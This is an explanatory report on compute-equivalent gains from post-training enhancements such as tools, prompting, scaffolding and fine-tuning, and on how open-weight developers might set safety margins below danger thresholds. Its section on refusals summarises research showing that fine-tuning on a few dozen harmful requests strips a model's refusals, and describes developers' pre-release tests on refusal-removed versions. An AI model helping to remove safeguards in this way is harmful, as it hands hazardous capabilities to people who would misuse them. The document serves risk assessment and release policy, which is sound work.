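# Compute-equivalent gains and safety margins for open-weight AI releases

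## Why a released model needs a safety margin

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Before publishing, a careful developer tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The developer then compares the results with a danger threshold, the capability level at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs protections that open release cannot provide.

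A model that tests below the threshold may still exceed it after release. The tests measure what the model can do on one day, with the tools and software the testers happened to give it. Other people may go on using the weights for years, and some of them will find ways to get more out of the model. A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between measured capability and the threshold to allow for that later improvement and for errors in the measurement.

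One possible unit for measuring a safety margin is training compute, roughly the amount of calculation that went into making the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this unit to express how much a finished model gains from cheap later improvements. It defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

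### Training and its cost

Developers build a large language model in two stages. The first and more expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The result is called the base model. The second stage, post-training, covers everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with useful replies.

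Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For pre-training, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making the prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

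Meta trained a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on one trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Another group later fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind on explanations written by larger models to produce Orca. The fine-tuning used six million examples of perhaps 1,000 tokens each, four times over. By the same rule, it took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which Davidson and colleagues put at 2.5% of the original training compute. They estimated that Orca roughly matched a model with ten times its training compute.

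Compute works as a unit because models in the same family tend to improve fairly steadily as training compute grows, provided that model size and data grow in sensible proportion. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Harm comes from what a model can do, and that can differ a good deal between two models trained with the same compute.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after pre-training. The 2023 paper sorted such techniques into five types.

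| Type | What changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model learns to call other software | A chatbot passes a long multiplication to a calculator instead of guessing the digits |
| Prompting | The wording of the request | A user pastes in one solved exercise before asking for the next |
| Scaffolding | A program runs the model in steps and passes notes between copies of it | One copy plans a trip, other copies look up trains and hotels, and the program keeps the list |
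| Solution choice | The model gives many answers and a rule picks one | Fifty attempts at a sum come out as 5 and twenty as 4, so the program submits 5 |
| Data | The fine-tuning material gets better | A team fine-tunes a model on science papers after restoring formulas that ordinary text cleaning had stripped out |

The types overlap in practice. An AI agent, meaning a model that plans and acts over many steps, usually combines scaffolding with tools and special prompts. The breadth of the benefit also varies. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, while asking a model to reason step by step helps with many kinds of problem. A narrow enhancement can still be harmful. Davidson and colleagues pointed to a group of chemists who connected a language model to robotic laboratory equipment, which improved the model in the sort of field a developer might worry about.

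These techniques matter for release decisions because they are inexpensive. In the 2023 survey, fine-tuning for an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The same paper estimated that the compute to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost around $50 million. For a model of that cost, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Very few organisations can afford the original training run, but a university group, a small company or a reasonably funded criminal can afford the improvement.

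These figures exclude human labour, which can be substantial. Some enhancements also make the model much more expensive to run, in a few cases by a factor of 100 or more. That limits their use in a mass-market product, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who needs a good answer to a single dangerous question.

Some of the improvement is already in the model when the developer tests it. Instruction fine-tuning counted as an enhancement in the 2023 paper, but a developer today would be unlikely to release a chat model without it. A margin has to cover only the remaining gain, which is the improvement still available beyond what the developer had applied at the time of testing. This gain is large if the developer tested a bare model, and smaller if the developer put serious effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do before recording its capability.

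### What changes when the weights are public

Enhancements also improve hosted models, which people can reach only through a company's servers, but the company can respond. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host keeps: monitoring usage, limiting how fast anyone sends requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, cutting off a customer and shutting the model down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can fine-tune the model, combine it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent and pass the result on, all without the developer's consent and possibly without its knowledge.

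A new scaffold might appear nine months after release and make models of a certain size much better at finding software flaws. A company with a hosted model can test it with that scaffold, see that it now crosses the threshold, and restrict the relevant uses the same week. A company that has published its weights can run the same test on its own copy, but it cannot restrict the copies already in circulation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends fresh tests whenever post-training methods, tool use or agent abilities change materially. With an open model, outsiders make many of these changes privately, so the developer cannot see or test them.

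*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open release irreversible, in the sense that a developer can withdraw a download page but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts its model can later correct a mistaken estimate of future improvement, but an estimate for an open-weight model has to be right, or at least cautious enough, on the day of release. Davidson and colleagues therefore thought that a developer who monitors how customers use a model and can intervene may need a smaller safety margin.

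Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 account of how the AI company Thinking Machines decides on releases, places this arrangement between ordinary hosted access and publication. Customers can get more dangerous work out of the model by fine-tuning it than through plain requests, but the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its developer is in much the same position as one that published them.

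None of this shows that developers should keep weights private. Open models let people work without sending their data to a company, adapt a model to a neglected language, and audit it independently. People go without these benefits for as long as a wide safety margin keeps a model unpublished.

A reasonable objection to asking for a margin at all is that if an equally capable model is already available for download, one more adds little risk, and a new enhancement will improve both alike. Thinking Machines relied largely on this reasoning when it released its Inkling models, concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. For a model of middling capability, the argument seems strong to the extent that the older models really are comparable in the dangerous domain. It doesn't apply to a model that would become the strongest one available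 for download, because that model has no existing equal. And if every developer compares its model only with the last release, a series of small steps can take the whole field past a threshold without any single release looking like the cause.

The room for such steps may be small in some fields. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading open and closed models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A developer with results like these cannot assume that the danger threshold is far off, although a score on one test is not itself such a threshold.

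### Refusals are a separate problem

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training. People often discuss this together with enhancements, since fine-tuning can both remove refusals and improve a model's abilities. The two need different treatment because removing refusals gives users access to abilities the model already has, while an enhancement makes the model more capable.

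Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They also rewrote dangerous questions in open-ended form and recorded how often each model complied. Then they removed the safeguards. One method was to fine-tune the models on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Compliance rose sharply. Accuracy depended mainly on model size, and the larger models kept their knowledge or improved on it slightly. The researchers multiplied accuracy by compliance to measure "effective dangerous capabilities".

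A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters for a safety margin. Suppose a model answers 60% of the dangerous questions correctly when it tries, but complies with only 5% of requests. Its effective score is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score rises to 57%. If an enhancement later raises accuracy to 80%, the score reaches 76%. The first increase is much larger, but the developer could have measured it exactly by removing the refusals before release and rerunning the test. It is also limited, because even full compliance would only bring the score to 60%. The second increase depends on techniques that may not exist at release, and no one has established a limit on such gains.

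A developer should therefore measure the distance to the threshold from a version of the model that does not refuse. A low score from a model that declines to answer says little about what the weights contain, and to count the difference as a safety margin would be a mistake. (The "safety gap" of Dombrowski and colleagues is the difference that removing safeguards makes, so it is something quite different from a safety margin, in spite of the similar name.)

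Thinking Machines ran this kind of check on Inkling by fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests. Those versions showed no new uplift on its tests in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. This is useful evidence about refusals, but it is little evidence of how far a determined group could raise the model's ability in those fields. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a more direct test of that, in which researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release.

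### From a buffer to a multiple of compute

In the policy discussion of their 2023 paper, Davidson and colleagues recommended that anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities use the best enhancements available at the time and treat the result as a lower bound, because better enhancements may follow. They therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures, such as restricting deployment, would begin at a capability level below the one that causes concern. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy as an existing example. To put a buffer into practice, they suggested lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass, but they did not propose a buffer measured in compute.

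In a March 2024 write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessment, Eli and Joel argued that any assessment of the risk from publishing a model, or from having one stolen or leaked, should account for later enhancements, since people will keep adding them to the same base model. They also tried to estimate how quickly the gains grow over time, but said their estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and concluded that a good forecast would require new experiments.

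The need for a figure has become more practical since then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, calls for concrete and testable criteria for release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, set out a policy in December 2026 that requires a documented margin before it publishes its most capable weights, but that the policy relies on expert judgment and gives no number.

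Compute-equivalent gains look like a way to set a safety margin. Most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey had an estimated gain above 5, which means each improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A developer might therefore release a model only if one trained with five times the compute would stay below the danger threshold. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the comparison would be with a model trained using about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which could have 29 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion training tokens.

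The rule is attractive because developers already plan their training runs in compute and often have models of several sizes to compare. But using it means assuming that a gain measured on, say, mathematics problems also holds for the dangerous task. Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute. The factor of 5 also describes single techniques, measured against the baselines of the time. An outsider may combine several techniques, and the developer may have applied some before testing. The true remaining gain could therefore be larger or smaller than 5.

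## How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues calculated the factor of 5 in the last example from test scores that other researchers had reported. They trained no models for their survey, but found a paper for each enhancement that reported results with and without it, and calculated the gain from those results.

In symbols, if a model with no enhancement (a plain model) took C FLOP to train, and a plain model would need C′ FLOP to reach the score that the enhancement gives, then:

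CEG = C′ / C

The 2023 paper calculates this in four steps:

1. Train a plain model with compute C and record its score, P.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute and record the new score, P*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to score P*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, a plain model trained with 10²³ FLOP might answer 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 55% once it can use a search engine. If plain models need 4 × 10²³ FLOP to score 55%, the CEG is 4. A CEG of 1 means the enhancement made no difference, and a CEG below 1 means it made the model worse.

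The definition assumes that every model in the comparison is compute-optimal, meaning that its developer divided compute between model size and training data in the proportion that gives the best result. A common rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. A CEG is also specific to a test, a model family (models that share a design and training data but differ in size), and a model size within that family. Web search, for instance, can have a different CEG for each combination of the three.

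Step 3 is the hardest, because the plain model with compute C′ usually does not exist. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI never trained that larger GPT-4o, so Epoch AI inferred the compute from how scores on benchmarks (standard tests) rise with training compute, and arrived at a gain of roughly 10.

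### Three ways to estimate the missing compute

The simplest method gives a lower bound, and needs only a small enhanced model that beats a larger plain one. In early 2023 a group of researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. They called the result Toolformer. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3:

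3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20

Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on these tests, so a plain model would need more than GPT-3's compute to match it, which puts Toolformer's CEG above 20. On question answering, the same method gave a lower bound of only 7, based on a comparison with OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even with a translation tool, so its CEG there was about 1.

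A lower bound depends heavily on which models exist. Google trained its PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens each, so the ratios of their sizes are also the ratios of their compute. The only possible bounds from this family are about 8 (62/8), 9 (540/62) and 67 (540/8). If an enhancement lifts the 62-billion model past the largest one, the bound is 9 regardless of the margin. The 2023 paper sometimes used the compute ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound when an enhanced model fell just short of a larger unenhanced one.

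A researcher who has scores for two plain models of different sizes can interpolate between them. For example, OpenAI compared two ways of training a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems and picks the best. One verifier learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the other learned from people's judgments of each step, a method called process supervision. With the answer-only verifier, a small model solved 52% of the problems, and a larger one with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute solved 72%. Process supervision added about 8 points.

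To turn those 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. A factor of 200 adds 20 points. Eight points is 8/20 of the way there on the logarithmic scale:

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

More generally, if R times the compute adds G points to a plain model, and the enhancement adds g points, then CEG = R^(g/G).

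The formula interpolates only when g is smaller than G. An agent scaffold called LATS beat a simpler scaffold by 39 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, while GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test. If GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, the formula gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. This calculation extrapolates to more than twice the measured gap between the two GPT models, and the tenfold difference was an estimate because OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model. Davidson and colleagues described the result as very uncertain.

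With three or more plain models, a researcher can fit a curve to their scores and then use it in reverse. If f(C) is the expected score of a plain model trained with compute C, then f⁻¹(P*) is the compute at which plain models would reach the enhanced score:

CEG = f⁻¹(P*) / C

The 2023 paper used straight lines and power laws for f. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so it cannot hold everywhere. Epoch AI noted in a later essay on software progress that assuming a straight line makes little sense for benchmark scores. An alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top and bottom of the scale.

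The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose plain models score 25% at 10²² FLOP, 50% at 10²³ and 75% at 10²⁴. A straight line that rises 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute fits all three scores exactly. A sigmoid on which the odds of a correct answer triple with each tenfold increase (1:3, 1:1, 3:1) also fits them exactly. If an enhancement lifts the largest model from 75% to 90%, the CEG on the straight line is 10^(15/25), or about 4. On the sigmoid, the CEG is 10, because the odds triple again, from 3:1 to 9:1. If the enhancement lifts the score to 95% instead, the CEG is about 6 on the straight line and about 48 on the sigmoid.

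### When more compute barely helps

All three methods compare the effect of the enhancement with the effect of extra compute. If extra compute does little on a particular test, even a modest enhancement looks equivalent to a very large increase in compute. The rows below show how sensitive the result is in the verifier example. The improvement is 8 points in every row, and only the plain models change.

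| Points that 200 times the compute adds to a plain model | CEG of an 8-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 3 |
| 20 | about 8 |
| 10 | about 70 |
| 5 | about 4,800 |

A flat baseline also magnifies small measurement errors. If the true figure in the last row were 7 points instead of 5, the CEG would be about 430, and if it were 3 points, 1.4 million. A two-point error in the first row hardly changes the CEG. Scores on many benchmarks vary by a point or two with the wording of the prompt or the sample of questions, so the higher the quoted CEG, the less reliable its exact value.

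The most extreme CEG in the 2023 paper is for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. In some tests, Google also took a majority vote over many attempts at each question. On MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 for fine-tuning with voting. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, the same procedure gave 5 and 6. Voting therefore multiplied the gain by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8k.

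A rough check shows that the larger estimate, 1,200,000, has little meaning. The smallest PaLM took about 4 × 10²² FLOP to train. Multiplying that by 1,200,000 gives more than 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 2,000 times the paper's estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues also thought some of these results were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause. A lower bound is safer because it needs no fitted line. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, so the CEG of the fine-tuning was above 67.

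A baseline can also slope downwards. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, a plain model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason step by step, raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. But the formula divided this improvement by a negative slope and gave Davidson and colleagues a CEG of 0.05, which would mean the prompt did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. They call this estimate meaningless.

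The CEG is undefined for tasks that a language model cannot do without a scaffold. A plain model only produces text, so it cannot operate laboratory equipment, or test a program and fix what fails. Its score stays at zero whatever its size, so C′ does not exist. The 2023 paper gives no CEG for many agent scaffolds for this reason.

These undefined cases matter a good deal for release decisions because much of what a developer fears from an open-weight model, such as breaking into a network over many steps, is agent work. An average of the gains that researchers can calculate leaves out the enhancements that let a model do something entirely new, and readers may not notice the omission.

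There are two partial remedies. One is to use a test that models can attempt without a scaffold. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompts, which gives a CEG above 10. The other is to give every model a simple scaffold and measure what a better one adds. The result covers only the improvement over the simple scaffold, but that is probably what a developer wants, since it would have tested its model with some scaffold before release.

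### Undertrained and mismatched baselines

A CEG can also be too high because the larger plain model used its training compute inefficiently. Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which gave a CEG of about 9. But the largest PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. If the same compute had been better divided between parameters and training tokens, the plain model would have scored higher and the CEG would have been lower.

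Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with later models from Anthropic, which were probably better trained for their size. Except on Aqua, the CEG now ranged from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to 2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They attributed the drop from 9 partly to the new models being less undertrained and partly to most of the new tests involving less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where reasoning step by step helps most. The data cannot separate these two effects, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to correcting the baseline. The new figures also rest on only two model sizes.

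The Toolformer bound has a similar weakness. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a standard formula that predicts a model's error on ordinary text from its parameters N and training tokens D:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In the formula, its limited size contributes 0.06 to the error and its limited data 0.25, so OpenAI would have done better with a smaller model and more text. A compute-optimal model could have reached the same total error with about 1 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. Against that model, the Toolformer bound falls from 20 to about 7. This correction is rough, since the formula predicts error on ordinary text and Toolformer's gains were on benchmarks, but it suggests that a supposed lower bound may exceed the true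 gain if the larger model's size and training data were poorly balanced.

C′/C can also come out too small. Developers often train small open models on far more text than the rule of 20 suggests, because extra training improves a model without increasing the compute needed to run it. Such a model used more training compute than it needed to reach its score, so C is too large.

Comparisons between model families add a different kind of error. Davidson and colleagues counted two such comparisons, Toolformer and Orca, among the 13 estimates in their 2023 paper. They compared Orca with ChatGPT, which has a different design and training data, and whose training compute is unpublished. They assumed that ChatGPT took between 4 and 24 times as much compute as Orca and chose a middle value, so Orca's CEG of 10 depends on a guess about another company's model.

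Orca's CEG also leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the larger models whose outputs it was trained on. This method, called distillation, helps a small model catch up, but as Epoch AI pointed out, it does not let a developer exceed the best model already trained. Outsiders therefore couldn't use it to improve a released model that was already the strongest in existence, but many open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones and may still be improved this way.

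### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

The same enhancement may have a larger CEG on a given test when applied to a large model than to a small one. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. They calculated each CEG at the model size used in the enhancement's original paper and did not extrapolate it to other sizes.

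The most careful measurements of this effect come from pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs for language models, the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current models, and the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). They trained small models of each type on web text, the Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and recorded how well each predicted the next token. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26. (An appendix to a later version of the paper gives 7.9 instead of 6.3.)

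If an improvement has the same CEG at every scale, the enhanced curve is a copy of the plain one, shifted sideways. Here the curves had different slopes, which imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. Most of the other changes the group tested did not show this growth. Four later refinements of the Transformer gave a combined gain of only 1.3, with little sign of change across scales.

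When a gain varies in this way, its size also depends on how it is defined. Davidson and colleagues asked how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one. Gundlach and colleagues define their measure by how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. The two definitions agree when the gain is constant, but they give different results for the LSTM and the Transformer. An LSTM needs about 26 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But according to the fitted curves, a Transformer needs only about a tenth of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is a gain of about 10. The first definition suits a safety margin better, since the developer already has a model of fixed size and wants to know how much an enhancement could improve it.

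That version can't be measured directly for the largest model in a family, because the comparison would need a larger plain model and none exists. The developer has to extrapolate the curve for plain models or use a CEG measured on smaller models.

Applying a gain measured on one model to another is risky. Suppose researchers measured a gain of 5 on a model trained with 10²² FLOP, and a developer plans to release one trained with 10²⁵. If the gain is constant, it is still 5. If it grows as quickly as the Transformer's advantage did, it is about 70. If it shrinks at the same rate, it is below 1, and the enhancement reduces performance. A safety margin based on a gain of 5 would be far too small if the gain grows and unnecessary if it shrinks.

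There is no established rule for choosing between these cases. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) found no work that relates compute to CEG for post-training as Gundlach and colleagues do for pre-training. It says that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers likely gains more at larger scales, because a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce its successes. Filtering the training data may gain less at larger scales, since one paper it cites found that filtering helps when compute is limited but hurts when compute is plentiful. It would be a mistake to apply the factor of 2.4 to a new prompt or scaffold, but the LSTM result shows that the assumption of a constant gain needs to be checked.

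An experiment at one model size cannot show whether a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) holds at other sizes. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests in which researchers added three design and software changes to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured a combined CEG of 3.5. The tests compared models under the same conditions, which the surveys of published results often could not do, but they covered only one size and no post-training enhancements. A technique that does little for a small model may still help a larger one. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its benefits were not obvious on the small models of 2019, but it became valuable as models grew.

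Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, can differ widely between scales. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant factor of about 2. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain grew with compute in both studies, but its size differed considerably between them.

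Even with measurements at several sizes, a long extrapolation can be far off. Gundlach and colleagues tested their own by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The estimated total gain at the scale of the largest models of 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, against a central value of 3,360. The LSTM measurements stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI was sceptical of extrapolating the pattern to 10²³. A developer with models at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP who plans a release at 10²⁵ has to extrapolate much less far, and can still test the enhancement on the release model itself. That test would measure how many points the enhancement adds, even if their equivalent in compute remains uncertain.

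The choice of baseline can also make methods seem to improve when they haven't. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger models. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows a tenfold improvement in methods since 2018, even though the developers have introduced no new methods since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar case for a series of steadily larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The gain grew by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but did not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers. Someone setting a safety margin should therefore measure gains against the version of the model that the developer tested.

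### A checklist for a quoted gain

- What did the plain model lack, and did the developer's own model lack it too when tested?
- How many points did the enhancement add, and on which test?
- How many points does ten times the compute add to plain models on that test? If it is only a few, the CEG may be wrong by orders of magnitude.
- Is the figure a lower bound, an interpolation or the result of a fitted curve? If it lies beyond the largest plain model tested, would a different curve change it?
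- Do the models belong to one family, with sensible proportions of data to parameters and published training compute?
- Does the figure mean extra compute for a plain model or compute saved by an enhanced one?
- At how many model sizes did researchers measure the gain, and how much larger is the model that the developer wants to release?
- Which enhancements did the source leave out because their gain was undefined?

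## What the published estimates found

Most of the compute-equivalent gains people quote come from two sources, the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for reasoning models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* listed only one other estimate for post-training, an informal figure from Anthropic that came with no explanation.

### The 2023 survey

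The survey covers techniques from 2020 to 2023, mostly for GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that period. Several of these techniques are now standard in released models, so the table is a poor guide to how much a current model could still gain. "Over" marks a lower bound. An inference cost of 1 means the model takes no more compute to run than before.

| Type | Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple) |
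|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1 to over 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | WebGPT: uses a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Tools | RETRO: looks up similar text while predicting | about 1 to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Prompting | Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the request | about 2 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
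| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that explores several courses of action | over 10 | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | about 200 |
| Solution choice | AlphaCode: better fine-tuning and selection of programs | about 6 | about 0.45% | under 2 |
| Data | Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | about 5 to over 67 | about 10% | 1 |
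| Data | Orca: fine-tuning on explanations from larger models | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that the model wrote itself | over 22 | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings | 1 to over 3,900 | about 0.31% | 1 |

Minerva required an unusually large amount of one-time compute. Google used about 710,000 chip-hours to fine-tune it, compared with 7.4 million to pre-train PaLM. Compute figures also leave out human labour. Process supervision took only about 0.001% of the training compute, but people had to label 800,000 solution steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

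The compute needed to run the techniques varies far more. Verification uses about 200 times as much compute per answer, because the model writes 100 candidate solutions and a verifier then reads each one. LATS tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, for up to 80 calls. Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either in fine-tuning or in use.

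### How much one technique can vary

The ranges in the table are wide because the same technique can help much more on some tasks than on others. Toolformer's gain, for instance, ranged from about 1 on translation to over 20 on facts and arithmetic. Few-shot prompting had a gain of over 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but only about 2 on two question-answering tests. RETRO, which searches a large database for passages similar to the one it is continuing, had a gain of 43 on Wikipedia text and almost none on two of the other three datasets.

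InstructGPT has the widest range of estimated gains. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then trained it further to produce the answers that human raters preferred. When judges compared the models' answers, the first stage helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and the second helped more than making it another 130 times larger. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these figures to get a gain of 3,900, but called this measure overly optimistic because the training had optimised for human preference. On a test of common misconceptions and two summarisation tests, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which gives a gain of over 130. On many other language tests, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement.

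A developer estimating what instruction tuning does for hazardous chemistry would have to choose between gains of 1, 130 and 3,900 according to how closely the chemistry task resembles the tests behind each number. Even the closest test may be a poor match, because the survey reports no gain for any dangerous task.

The estimates also depend on the starting point. The WebGPT figure of 13 comes from comparing models fine-tuned on different numbers of browsing demonstrations. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The figure therefore measures the value of more demonstrations, and the value of having a browser at all could be quite different. The gain of over 22 for self-written puzzles is relative to a model with no fine-tuning for programming. In a separate experiment, a small model solved 7.5% of problems without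 fine-tuning, 21.5% after training on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after training on solutions that a program had checked. Someone who had already trained the model on unchecked solutions would gain only 16.7 percentage points from the checking.

### Why "most above 5" is not an average

Davidson and colleagues reported that most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some above 20. Because of how they collected these figures, the results don't establish the benefit of a typical technique on a typical task.

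Davidson and colleagues could use only comparisons that other researchers had published. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to test it where they expect it to work. They are also more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison makes the technique look good, and a CEG can't be calculated without that comparison. Davidson and colleagues warned that the highest figures may therefore come from tests on which extra training compute improves results only slightly, and may not apply to other tests.

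The estimate for each benchmark was generally the highest gain from all the valid pairs of models, which favoured high estimates. On a collection of web text, for example, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters beat a plain one with 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 8, and a RETRO model with 425 million beat a plain one with 7.5 billion, a ratio of about 17. If the true gain is the same at both sizes, 17 is the right bound to keep because it is tighter. But if the gain differs between sizes, or if chance variation in the scores helped one of the pairs, keeping the highest gain means reporting the most favourable case.

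They also made some choices that tended to lower their estimates. When there were several plain baselines, they used the strongest, and when they wanted the effect of a single enhancement in WebGPT or InstructGPT, they excluded pairs that mixed in others. Many of the figures are also lower bounds. "Over 20" might mean 21 or 200, so an average of the printed numbers could be too low for the tests concerned and still much too high for tasks in general.

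Others have also reported the survey's figures differently. Epoch AI summarises the gains from individual techniques as "usually 5× to 30×". Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, writing about agent scaffolds, give 10 to 100 for some techniques and about 10 for LATS, for which the survey gives a lower bound of 10 on one programming test. The survey itself is inconsistent on Minerva with majority voting. Its discussion gives a gain of 30 on science tests, but its summary table lists over 6, and the fitted estimates are 6 and 12.

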